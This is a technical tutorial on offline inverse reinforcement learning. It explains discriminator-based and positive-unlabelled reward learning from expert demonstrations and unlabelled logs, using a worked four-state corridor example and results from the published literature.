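# Learning a reward or cost from expert demonstrations and unlabelled data in offline inverse reinforcement learning

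## What is given and what is to be learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a reward, a number that scores each of its steps. Somebody has to define that reward first, and for many tasks nobody can do it well. For example, most people recognise careful driving when they see it, but few could write a formula for it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour that people take to be good and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the offline version, the learner has only a fixed collection of recordings and cannot try anything out. A few of the recordings come from an expert. The rest are a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and no one has labelled which is which.

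### The terms, in a corridor with four states

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, M. It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

One example is a corridor with four states, Start (S), Hall (H), Goal (G) and Trap (T). From Start, the agent can wait or enter the Hall. From the Hall, it can wait, enter the Goal or enter the Trap. The Trap has no exit, and the second step at the Goal ends the task. Every action always has its intended effect.

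A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The reward, r(s, a), is the number that a policy should accumulate, and a cost, c(s, a), is the number it should avoid, so that one is the negative of the other up to scale. The discount, γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and J(π) is its expected value under a policy:

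J(π) = E_π[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In the corridor, γ is 0.8, and each move gives the reward of the state it lands in (a wait is a move that lands in the same state). Suppose the reward is 1 at the Goal and 0 everywhere else. The quickest route, S, H, G, G, gives rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Waiting once at Start delays these rewards by a step and lowers the return to 1.15.

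The last term is the occupancy measure, ρ_π(s, a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · Probability(s_t = s and a_t = a)

For the quickest route, the occupancy measure is 1 for entering the Hall, 0.8 for entering the Goal, 0.64 for staying there and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 1.44 again. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) states the general result that J(π) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy from the occupancy measure. Behaving like the expert is therefore equivalent to visiting the same state-action pairs as often as the expert does, and several of the methods below rely on this.

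### Two datasets and no rewards

The learner has a small set of expert demonstrations, D_E, and a large unlabelled log, D_U. Neither contains rewards, and the learner cannot collect more data.

This situation arises naturally in robotics. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory that accumulates recordings from people steering a robot by hand, from scripted routines and from other learning programs on the same machine. Running a half-trained policy on the arm is slow and expensive, and a usable reward for the task may not exist. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) points to self-driving cars and medicine, where trying out mediocre intermediate policies can be unethical as well as expensive. A hospital has years of treatment records and can perhaps ask a good physician for a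 few worked cases, but it cannot let a learner experiment on patients.

Żołna and colleagues allow D_U to contain poor attempts at the task, behaviour from some other task, and a smaller proportion of successes than D_E has. For each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, they had 8,000 episodes and used between 161 and 298 of them as demonstrations. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so most successes stayed in D_U, unlabelled. In a second group of simulated tasks, mostly locomotion, D_E ranged from 1 to 53 episodes.

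The corridor has the same structure in miniature. Recordings there stop after four steps. D_E holds one episode:

- S, H, G, G

D_U holds five:

- S, H, G, G
- S, S, H, H
- S, H, T, T
- S, S, H, T
- S, S, H, T

Counting how often each state occurs gives the state frequencies p_E and p_U.

| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_E (expert) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p_U (unlabelled) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

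These counts are undiscounted, so they differ slightly from an occupancy measure. One unlabelled episode in five is a success identical to the demonstration, but it isn't marked as one in the log. The episode S, S, H, H is harder to classify because the agent was in the Hall when the recording stopped and might have gone on to either the Goal or the Trap.

### Why copying the actions falls short

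The obvious first approach is behaviour cloning (BC), which treats the problem as supervised learning. It chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in each recorded state. BC needs no reward and no new data, but it requires choosing which recordings to clone.

Cloning D_E alone would solve the corridor, because the expert passed through both states where there is a choice. Cloning is less reliable in larger tasks, because a small error puts the policy in a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes a bigger error. Ho and Ermon call this compounding error and conclude that cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. Their results partly support this. On a simulated humanoid learning to move, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, but on Reacher, another control task, it needed fewer demonstrations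 than the method they proposed.

Cloning everything has the opposite fault, because it reproduces what people in the log usually do. Across all six corridor episodes, people in the Hall entered the Trap three times, entered the Goal twice, and waited once. A policy that acts in those proportions ends up in the Trap 60% of the time, and its return is about 0.50, compared with the expert's 1.44.

Whether it is better to clone only the demonstrations or all the data depends on the log. On an arm task that Żołna and colleagues call Slide, cloning the demonstrations scored 181 and cloning all the data scored 103. On a banana-stacking task, cloning the demonstrations scored 129 and cloning all the data scored 210. An offline learner given the same recordings with the true rewards attached scored 312 on Slide and 300 on banana stacking. So the experience in the log was good enough to train much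 better policies, but cloning does not identify which parts of it to use. Adding more poor data lowers the score from cloning everything, which fell by 37% on a walking task after the team doubled the log with episodes from weak policies.

A reward would supply the missing scores for the steps in D_U. The learner could then keep or drop each step based on its own score, however good or bad the rest of the episode was.

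### Inverse reinforcement learning and two of its descendants

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. The paper first characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and then derives three algorithms. Two of them assume that the whole policy is available, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is the realistic case. A great many rewards fit the observed behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

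Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heuristic with a probability model. Describe each path ζ by its feature counts f_ζ, for instance how many miles of motorway it contains, and let the reward be a weighted sum of those features with weights θ. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average feature counts. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, on the grounds that any other would build in preferences for which the data give no warrant. That distribution has a simple form:

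P(ζ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · f_ζ)

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, because it treats mistakes as improbable rather than impossible. Fitting the reward parameters θ means maximizing the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and its gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the learner's expected feature counts.

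The corridor is small enough to work through by hand. Let the features be the number of visits to each state. Ten different four-step paths lead out of Start. With all weights at zero, each path has probability 0.10, and the learner's expected visits are 1.8 to Start, 1.4 to the Hall, 0.4 to the Goal and 0.4 to the Trap. The expert's counts are 1, 1, 2 and 0. The gradient is the expert's counts minus the learner's expected visits, or −0.8, −0.4, +1.6 and −0.4, so the Goal's weight rises and the others fall. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the expert's path from 0.10 to 0.76. This changes the learner's expected visits, so they must be recomputed before the next step.

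Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The route that the fitted model rated most likely overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. Assuming that drivers take the fastest road gave 72.4%, and the best rival learning method 77.7%, so the gain over other ways of learning a reward was real but small. A later variant, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, became the usual one; Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation in the field. In terms of a cost, it solves

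maximise over c: [ min over π of ( E_π[c] − entropy(π) ) ] − E_expert[c]

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of policy π. In words, find a cost that is low for the expert and high for every other policy, including the policy that does best against it.

Ho and Ermon analysed this objective and proved that finding the best cost, with no limits on the cost function, and then training a policy on it yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. This suggested matching the occupancy measure directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps. It runs the current policy and records the state-action pairs, trains a classifier D to distinguish the learner's pairs from the expert's, and adjusts the policy to lower the cost log D. In Ho and Ermon's convention, D is near 1 on pairs that look like the learner's and near 0 on pairs that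 look like the expert's, so a low cost means expert-like behaviour. Without its entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used for only one task, the procedure reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. On the larger of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size.

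### The learner's own visits

Both methods compare the expert with the learner. The learner's policy keeps changing, so each round requires knowing which states the current policy visits.

Ziebart and colleagues could calculate this because they had a complete map of their road network, which contained over 300,000 segments. Their algorithm sweeps backwards and then forwards through the map to compute the expected visits without running the policy. The corridor calculation above also relied on a complete map, since listing the ten paths requires knowing that the Trap has no exit. Without a map, the direct way to find out where a policy goes is to run it. GAIL does this extensively from the start. Ho and Ermon report that it used about as much interaction with the environment as training their experts from the true rewards.

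In the offline setting, the learner has no model of the environment's dynamics and cannot interact with the environment. Jarboui and Perchet explain that this conflicts with the usual algorithms at two steps of each round, because those algorithms need new trajectories from the learner both to improve the policy and to update the cost. Earlier work had already addressed learning a policy from fixed logs, but Jarboui and Perchet found no offline solution for updating the cost.

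Żołna and colleagues tried running an off-policy version of GAIL, built to reuse old data, on a log and got returns close to zero. They suspect the policy-learning half but give no detailed figures, so the result is a reason for caution about applying GAIL directly offline and does not establish which half fails. The methods that work offline either compare the expert with the log instead of with the learner, or estimate the learner's visits from the log.

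### A good policy, or the expert's reasons

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for a recovered reward, and it has to meet very different standards for each. It could be used to acquire skilled behaviour, or to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is actually optimising.

If the aim is skilled behaviour on this task, the reward is only a means to a good policy, and any reward that produces one in training will do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledged that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but showed that its policy performs close to the expert's under that unknown reward. Ho and Ermon went further and asked why one should learn a cost at all when the goal is to act. Żołna and colleagues and Jarboui and Perchet also belong in this group, since they judge their methods by how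 well the resulting policies perform.

The other aim is to learn the reward itself. Ziebart and colleagues converted their fitted weights into seconds to show how much a taxi driver dislikes a turn or a mile of local road, and proposed using the weights to recommend routes. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, give the example of recorded traffic on freeway entry ramps, which might show how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. For this aim, a reward that yields the right behaviour for the wrong reasons is a failure, even if it passes every test on the original task.

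The expert's single episode in the corridor fits both a reward of 1 at the Goal and 0 elsewhere, and a reward that also subtracts 10 for every step in the Trap. Both make S, H, G, G the best route, so someone who only wants a policy for this corridor can use either. But the best policies differ if the floor becomes slippery and an attempt to enter the Goal ends in the Trap one time in five. Under the first reward, the attempt is still the better choice, with an expected return from the Hall of 1.44 compared with 0 for waiting. Under the second, its expected return is −8.56, so it is best to stay in the Hall forever.

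## Learning a reward by telling the two datasets apart

The demonstrations come from experts and the unlabelled log is of mixed quality, so the dataset a step comes from is weak evidence of how good it is. The simplest offline methods turn that evidence into a reward.

### Flat rewards

A flat reward is 1 for every expert step and 0 for every unlabelled step. The idea comes from soft Q imitation learning, an online method that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) introduced in *SQIL*. The method fills the learner's memory with demonstrations at reward 1, adds the learner's own new steps at reward 0, and draws half of every training batch from each source.

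These crude labels can work because reinforcement learning passes value backwards. A step with reward 0 gains value if it leads to a demonstrated state, so the learner has an incentive to return after it drifts off course, which cloning does not provide. Reddy and colleagues tested this in a racing game by starting the car at right angles to the track, a position that no demonstration contained. Their method scored 375, cloning scored −45 and the expert scored 480.

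As the learner improves, more of its own steps look like the expert's, but they still enter the memory with reward 0. The same behaviour then appears with both the expert's reward and 0, and the learner in effect averages the two. Drawing equal numbers of steps from the two sources keeps this average at or above 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the new steps. At the default of λ = 1, the average is at least one half.

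Offline, logged steps replace the new steps that the learner would collect. An experiment by Reddy and colleagues suggests this could hurt performance. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, their method succeeded 89% of the time when the learner supplied the new steps, 47% when a random policy did, and 12% when there were none. The source of the steps with reward 0 therefore matters, and logged steps don't come from the learner. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tried flat rewards offline on a simulated robot arm. These rewards worked well for putting an object into a box, but did worse than cloning the demonstrations on insertion and sliding tasks.

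### The discriminator and its best possible answer

Żołna and colleagues call their offline method offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL). It uses the flat labels to train a classifier, the discriminator, and takes the classifier's output R(s), a number between 0 and 1, as the reward. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy:

L(D_E, D_U) = E over D_E of [ −log R(s) ] + E over D_U of [ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

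The first term is small when R is near 1 on expert states, and the second is small when R is near 0 on unlabelled states. Ho and Ermon's D uses the opposite convention, with values near 0 for expert data. Because each term is an average, the two datasets count equally even though the unlabelled dataset is much larger.

To find the best R, collect everything in the loss that concerns a single state:

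−p_E(s) log R(s) − p_U(s) log(1 − R(s))

If R can take any value at any state, each state can be minimised on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to R(s) to zero gives

−p_E(s)/R(s) + p_U(s)/(1 − R(s)) = 0, so R*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_U(s))

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves the same result for a classifier that separates real from generated samples, and interprets the output as a probability. If a coin toss decides which dataset to draw a random state from, and the state drawn is s, then R*(s) is the probability that it came from the expert dataset.

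In the corridor, the numbers are:

| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_E (expert) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p_U (unlabelled) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Density ratio, p_E / p_U | 0.63 | 0.83 | 5 | 0 |
| R* | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 |

Averaging the flat labels in each state, with the two datasets weighted equally, gives the same last row. At the Goal, for example, label 1 has weight 0.50 from the expert data and label 0 has weight 0.10 from the log, so the average label is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) = 0.83.

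R* depends only on the density ratio w = p_E / p_U, through R* = w / (1 + w). It is one half where the expert and unlabelled data have equal density, and it rises towards 1 where the expert density is much higher. Some later methods use log w as the reward instead.

### Why the score is not the expert's reward

R* depends partly on how often each state appears in the unlabelled data, which has nothing to do with what the expert wants. In the corridor, its ranking looks sensible, with the Goal at the top and the Trap at the bottom. But if four of the five unlabelled episodes had been S, H, G, G and the fifth S, H, T, T, the Goal's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.56, and Start and the Hall would both move to 0.50, even though the corridor, the expert and the true reward would be unchanged.

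The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. The true reward is 0 in the Hall, but R* gives 0.45 for every step there. Over four steps, the expert's route still earns the most, a discounted 1.65 compared with 1.11 for entering the Hall and waiting. Without a time limit, waiting in the Hall forever earns more: 0.4545 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.27, compared with 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 1.50 for moving from the Hall to the Goal, where the task ends. A learner that maximised R* would therefore never reach the Goal, and its true return would be 0.

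This is a form of survival bias. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the known problems of giving a discriminator's reward at every step. ORIL's robot-arm episodes run for a fixed 400 steps, so a policy can't collect more reward by delaying success to prolong the episode.

R* is also undefined at states that neither dataset contains. A trained network still produces a number there, but the loss does not constrain it.

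### Good states with a bad label

One of the unlabelled corridor episodes is a success, but training treats its two steps at the Goal as negative examples. These are false negatives, good states treated as bad. Without that episode, the Goal would occur only in the demonstration and its score would rise from 0.83 to 1. If every episode in the log were a success like the demonstration, the Start, Hall and Goal would all score 0.50, and the reward would no longer distinguish between them. More data cannot fix this, because even the optimal scores have this problem. ORIL relies on the assumption that successes make up a smaller share of the log than of the demonstrations, which keeps the scores of successful states above one half.

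Żołna, Saharia and colleagues measured the harm from treating successful episodes as negatives in an online setting. Their learner moved around a small grid world and followed written instructions, such as going to a yellow key. Standard GAIL, which treats all of the learner's episodes as negatives, failed on all four levels they tried. They then used the true reward only to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, which reduced the experience needed by at least a factor of ten. The size of the effect may be different for a log, because an online learner produces more and more false negatives as it improves, whereas their share in a log is fixed from the start.

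There is also evidence that a wrong zero reward can be harmless. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took 10,000 expert steps with their true rewards on a simulated hopping robot and added about a million unlabelled steps, all with reward 0. Without the extra data, the learner scored 77.1. Adding unlabelled steps from an expert raised the score to 108.4, even though 0 was too low wherever the robot was earning reward. Adding steps from a mediocre policy instead lowered the score to 64.8.

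Their analysis explains the first of these results. Let f be the labelled share of the data at a given state and action, and r the true reward there. Including the unlabelled data with zero reward makes the average reward f·r, an error of (1 − f)·r. If the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution, f is the same everywhere, so all rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy doesn't change.

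A discriminator does worst when the two distributions are identical, because R* is then one half everywhere. The labelled steps in Yu and colleagues' experiment had true rewards, which separated good steps from bad ones within the expert data in a way that flat labels cannot. The result is therefore a good argument for using zeros alongside real reward labels, but a much weaker one for using them with demonstrations alone.

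### Memorising the demonstrations

The formula for R* gives useful scores in the corridor because the same four states keep recurring. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the best score is 1 at each frame of a demonstration, where p_U is 0, and 0 at each frame of the log, where p_E is 0. A discriminator that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the flat reward.

A learned reward improves on flat labels only if the network gives similar frames similar scores, so that a success in the log gets some of the reward given to a success in the demonstrations. The loss does not require this. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) constructs a network with a single hidden layer, and one hidden unit per sample, that separates any finite set of real samples from any finite set of generated ones. A modern image network has more than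 enough capacity to memorise a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations.

If some irrelevant feature differs between the datasets, the classifier may not need to memorise whole frames to tell them apart. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives the example of lighting. If the demonstrations come from a bright morning and the unlabelled data from many different days, brightness separates the two well but carries no information about the task.

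*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which a discriminator used details irrelevant to the task to tell demonstrations from the learner's episodes. A simulated arm had to lift a red cube while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. When the team started the learner's episodes from those same positions, the discriminator could no longer use them to identify the demonstrations, and the learner performed much better.

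They also recorded 25 demonstrations that they kept out of training. The discriminator's scores on the training demonstrations approached 1, but it scored the new ones below one half, as if the learner had produced them. It would also give low scores to successful episodes in a log. Taken to its limit, this overfitting gives a fixed reward of 1 for expert frames and 0 for the learner's. An agent trained on that reward scored less than 5 out of a possible 200 with the extra blocks present.

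False negatives, which are successes in the unlabelled dataset that are treated as negatives, make this worse. When that dataset contains mostly failures, the position of the red cube distinguishes it well from the demonstrations. The more successes it contains, the less the cube's position helps, and the more training pushes the classifier to use any other difference between the datasets.

### Altering the images and splitting the log

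The first of ORIL's two general defences against memorising is image augmentation, which changes each image at random before it reaches the discriminator. The recipe comes from Żołna, Reed and colleagues, who varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the image, added noise, and sometimes left out one of the camera views. Exact pixel values and overall brightness are then no longer reliable clues to which dataset an image came from.

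Augmentation cannot hide the positions of the blocks. They remain visible after a small crop, and the discriminator needs to see where the red cube is to judge whether the arm has lifted it. General limits on the network have the same problem. In the task with extra blocks, a discriminator with augmentation and no other constraint scored about 30 out of 200, compared with about 5 without augmentation.

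The second defence is to split the log, D_U, in half. ORIL trains the discriminator on the demonstrations and one half of D_U, then uses it to score all the data for policy learning. The discriminator may have memorised that every frame in the training half gets 0, but a success in the other half can still receive a high score for resembling the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues tried a few alternatives and found this simple split sufficient to prevent overconfident scores. However, it protects only half of the log and none of the demonstrations, which are all used to train both the discriminator and the policy.

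Splitting the unlabelled data also doesn't stop the discriminator from relying on an irrelevant feature that both halves share. If all the unlabelled data is darker than the demonstrations, a discriminator that relies on brightness will give both halves low scores.

### Unlearning what separates the first frames

Task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), which Żołna, Reed and colleagues proposed, deals with irrelevant features without requiring anyone to list them. It needs two sets of observations, one from each source, that differ only in irrelevant ways. These can come from running a random policy in both settings or, more easily, from the first few frames of each episode. Nobody has acted yet in those frames, so a discriminator that can already tell the expert's episodes from the others must be using something other than behaviour, such as the lighting or the layout of the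 blocks.

The offline version in ORIL takes the first ten observations of every episode. Call these sets D′_E and D′_U, and let R̄ be the discriminator's average score on a set. The new loss is

L(D_E, D_U) − 1[ R̄(D′_E) > R̄(D′_U) ] · L(D′_E, D′_U)

The bracket equals 1 if the early expert frames score higher on average than the early unlabelled frames, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, training proceeds as before. When it is 1, the minus sign reverses the loss on the early frames, so training pushes the discriminator to classify them worse. Lighting and block layout usually stay the same for the whole episode, so training the discriminator to rely on them less in the first ten frames should make it rely on them less in later frames too.

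The switch is essential because, if the reversed term were always on, the discriminator could lower the total loss without limit by scoring the early expert frames near 0 and the early unlabelled frames near 1. It would then still rely on the lighting, with the labels swapped. Turning the term off once the early expert frames no longer score higher leaves the discriminator scoring the two sets of early frames about equally. In the original online version, the switch turned on when the discriminator's accuracy on the early frames reached one half. Żołna and colleagues found that a switch based on the average score worked similarly well offline.

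In the lifting task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for the discriminator without the constraint. Without augmentation, TRAIL's score dropped to about 10, so the task needed both the constraint and augmentation. These scores come from online training, where the learner could collect new episodes.

The method depends on the early frames containing no meaningful behaviour. In the corridor, the first state is always Start, so the two averages are equal and the switch stays off. If the sets include the first two states, the expert has already moved to the Hall, while three of the five people in the log are still waiting at Start. Under R*, the expert's average is then 0.42 and the log's is 0.40, so the switch turns on and training would start to erase a real difference in behaviour. Żołna, Reed and colleagues saw a similar effect on two robot tasks,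 where using 1 to 20 early frames worked well and performance gradually declined beyond 20.

TRAIL also partly reduces the problem of false negatives. Once the discriminator can no longer identify the source of a frame from its lighting or layout, it has to give successes in the log nearly the same score as successes in the demonstrations. In the corridor that shared score would be 0.83, which is far better than the 0 that memorising would give. But the loss still counts successes in the log as negative examples, and the shared score falls as they become more common there. Xu and Denil attribute this problem to the negative label, and argue that the discriminator should treat such data as a mixture of successes and failures.

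## Positive-unlabelled losses

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists diagnosed diseases, but a missing diagnosis doesn't show that the patient is healthy. Successes in the log are also unlabelled, and the plain discriminator treats them as failures.

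### Subtracting the successes from the log

Suppose that a share η of the steps in the log is positive. PU learning calls η the class prior. "Positive" could mean several things, and here it means that the step belongs to a successful episode. If p₊ and p₋ are the state frequencies of the positive and negative steps, the log is the mixture

p_U(s) = η p₊(s) + (1 − η) p₋(s)

Assume for now that the demonstrations visit states as often as successes in general do, so that p₊ = p_E. If somebody had labelled the failures, the usual loss for separating successes from failures would be

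η · E over successes of [ −log R(s) ] + (1 − η) · E over failures of [ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

The demonstrations supply the first term. Nobody has labelled the failures, so the second term has to come from somewhere else. Rearranging the mixture gives (1 − η) p₋ = p_U − η p_E, and therefore

(1 − η) · E over failures of [ −log(1 − R) ] = E over D_U of [ −log(1 − R) ] − η · E over D_E of [ −log(1 − R) ]

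Substituting this into the usual loss removes every reference to labelled failures:

L_PU = η · E over D_E of [ −log R ] + E over D_U of [ −log(1 − R) ] − η · E over D_E of [ −log(1 − R) ]

The plain loss penalises a high score anywhere in the log, including on successes. The new last term subtracts the part of this penalty that falls on successes, which is estimated from the demonstrations.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) trace this loss to two papers by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama from 2014 and 2015. Kiryo and colleagues call it unbiased because, for any fixed classifier, its expected value equals the loss we would get with labelled failures.

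The best score follows in the same way as for the plain discriminator. The part of the loss that concerns a single state is

−η p_E(s) log R(s) − (p_U(s) − η p_E(s)) log(1 − R(s))

and setting its derivative to zero gives

R(s) = η p_E(s) / p_U(s), wherever this is at most 1

One of the five unlabelled corridor episodes is a success, so η is 0.2.

| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
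| p_E (expert) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p_U (unlabelled) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best score, plain loss | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Best score, PU loss with η = 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits in the log that belong to a success | 1 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The last two rows agree, so the PU score of a state is the probability that a visit to it in the log belongs to a successful episode. The Goal now gets the full score of 1, whereas the plain loss gave it a lower score because it also appears in the log. The scores average exactly η over the whole log.

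The plain discriminator's score is w / (1 + w) and the PU score is ηw, where w = p_E / p_U is the density ratio. Both scores rise with w, so they rank the states in the same order, but their relative sizes differ. The Goal scores less than twice as much as the Hall under the plain discriminator and six times as much under the PU loss, which can change the best policy.

The PU score equals η R* / (1 − R*), where R* is the plain score. For the Goal this is 0.2 × 0.83 / 0.17, or 1. Bekker and Davis credit Elkan and Noto with a similar result from 2008 for a single dataset in which some positives are labelled. A classifier that treats every unlabelled example as negative still ranks the examples correctly, and dividing its output by the fraction of positives that are labelled gives the true probability. So when the frequencies are known exactly, the PU loss adds only the value of η to the plain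 discriminator. Any further advantage has to come from how a network trains on limited data.

### A loss with no floor

The formula for the best score holds only where η p_E is at most p_U. Suppose somebody sets η to 0.5 in the corridor. At the Goal, η p_E is then 0.25 while p_U is only 0.10, so the loss subtracts more success than the log contains. The Goal's part of the loss becomes

−0.25 log R + 0.15 log(1 − R)

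This has no minimum. It is −0.32 at R = 0.9, −1.04 at R = 0.999 and −2.07 at R = 0.999999, and keeps falling as R approaches 1. A network uses the same weights for every state, so continually raising the Goal's score disturbs the other states' scores. If each state had its own separate score, the damage would be limited to the Goal.

The correct η does not prevent this when the states are camera images. A demonstration frame that never occurs in the log has p_U = 0, so the loss falls without limit as the frame's score approaches 1, for any positive η. Images almost never repeat exactly, so this applies to nearly every demonstration frame. Kiryo and colleagues state more generally that the estimated total loss has no lower limit if the classifier can represent any function and the loss on a single example has no upper limit.

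They also showed the problem in an experiment on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The training loss of a small neural network went below zero. On new digits, the network's loss started lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended higher. This happened even though the loss on each example was bounded, unlike the logarithms in L_PU.

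Other losses with a negative coefficient have the same fault. In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) study an online problem in which a few demonstrations have scores for how likely they are to be optimal. They point out that an earlier method's loss gives some high-scoring examples a negative coefficient, which pushes the classifier's output on them towards infinity. The classifier then rates the demonstrations that have scores too high and the rest too low.

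### The clamp

The two terms that L_PU takes from D_U and D_E to replace the failures estimate an average loss, multiplied by 1 − η. An average loss cannot be negative, so a negative estimate shows that the classifier has overfitted. Kiryo and colleagues therefore put a floor under it:

η · E over D_E of [ −log R ] + max{ 0, E over D_U of [ −log(1 − R) ] − η · E over D_E of [ −log(1 − R) ] }

The non-negative estimator is trained on small random batches, where the estimate can fall below zero by chance, so the algorithm allows values down to −β, where β is a slack parameter. Setting β to 0 allows no negative values, and a large enough β gives the unbiased method again. When the estimate on a batch falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the overfitting on that batch.

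The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. They tested the method with deep networks on four standard datasets, with 1,000 labelled positives each. The unbiased loss overfitted on all four, and adding the floor fixed this. On three datasets, the method with the floor also beat an ordinary classifier trained with a limited number of true negatives, and it did about as well on the fourth.

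The clamp helps reward learning when a network memorises its demonstrations. Under the plain loss, such a network can always reduce its loss by pushing the scores of all frames in the log, including successes, closer to 0. Under the clamped loss, very high scores on the demonstrations make the subtracted term large, so the estimate reaches its floor and lowering the scores in the log no longer reduces the loss. A success that resembles the demonstrations can then keep a high score.

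Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss encourages the classifier to call some proportion of the unlabelled data positive, but that which examples it chooses depends on how the network generalises. Those examples can include failures. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020), a paper on PU classifiers, raises the related objection that minimising either estimator penalises the negatives too little.

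The clamp also cannot correct a bad value of η. In the corridor with η = 0.5, scores of 0.95 for Start and the Hall, 0.9999 for the Goal and 0 for the Trap give a total loss of only 0.013, because the very high score at the Goal cancels the penalties at Start and the Hall and leaves the estimate at about zero. Pushing all three scores closer to 1 lowers the loss further. The loss now has a lower bound, but it approaches that bound by scoring every state on the expert's route nearly the same, so the reward gives almost no reason to move on from the Hall to the Goal. With η = 0.2, no state has a negative coefficient, so the clamp has no effect and the scores that minimise the loss are the ones in the table.

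### Why the data do not reveal η

The method needs a good value of η, but the two datasets do not determine one. They are consistent with any η for which subtracting η p_E from the log's frequencies leaves no negative values. In the corridor, both 0.1 and 0.2 meet this condition.

| Implied frequencies of the failures, p₋ | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.306 | 0.056 | 0.222 |
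| η = 0.2 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.250 |

Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding. If η is 0.1, half of the log's visits to the Goal belong to failures. Anyone who knows what the corridor is for can rule that out, but the state frequencies fit every η from 0 to 0.2 equally well. The upper limit is the smallest value of p_U / p_E in any state, here 0.10 / 0.50 at the Goal. Bekker and Davis describe the same ambiguity in general terms, noting that a lack of labels can mean either that there are few positives or that there are many but few were labelled.

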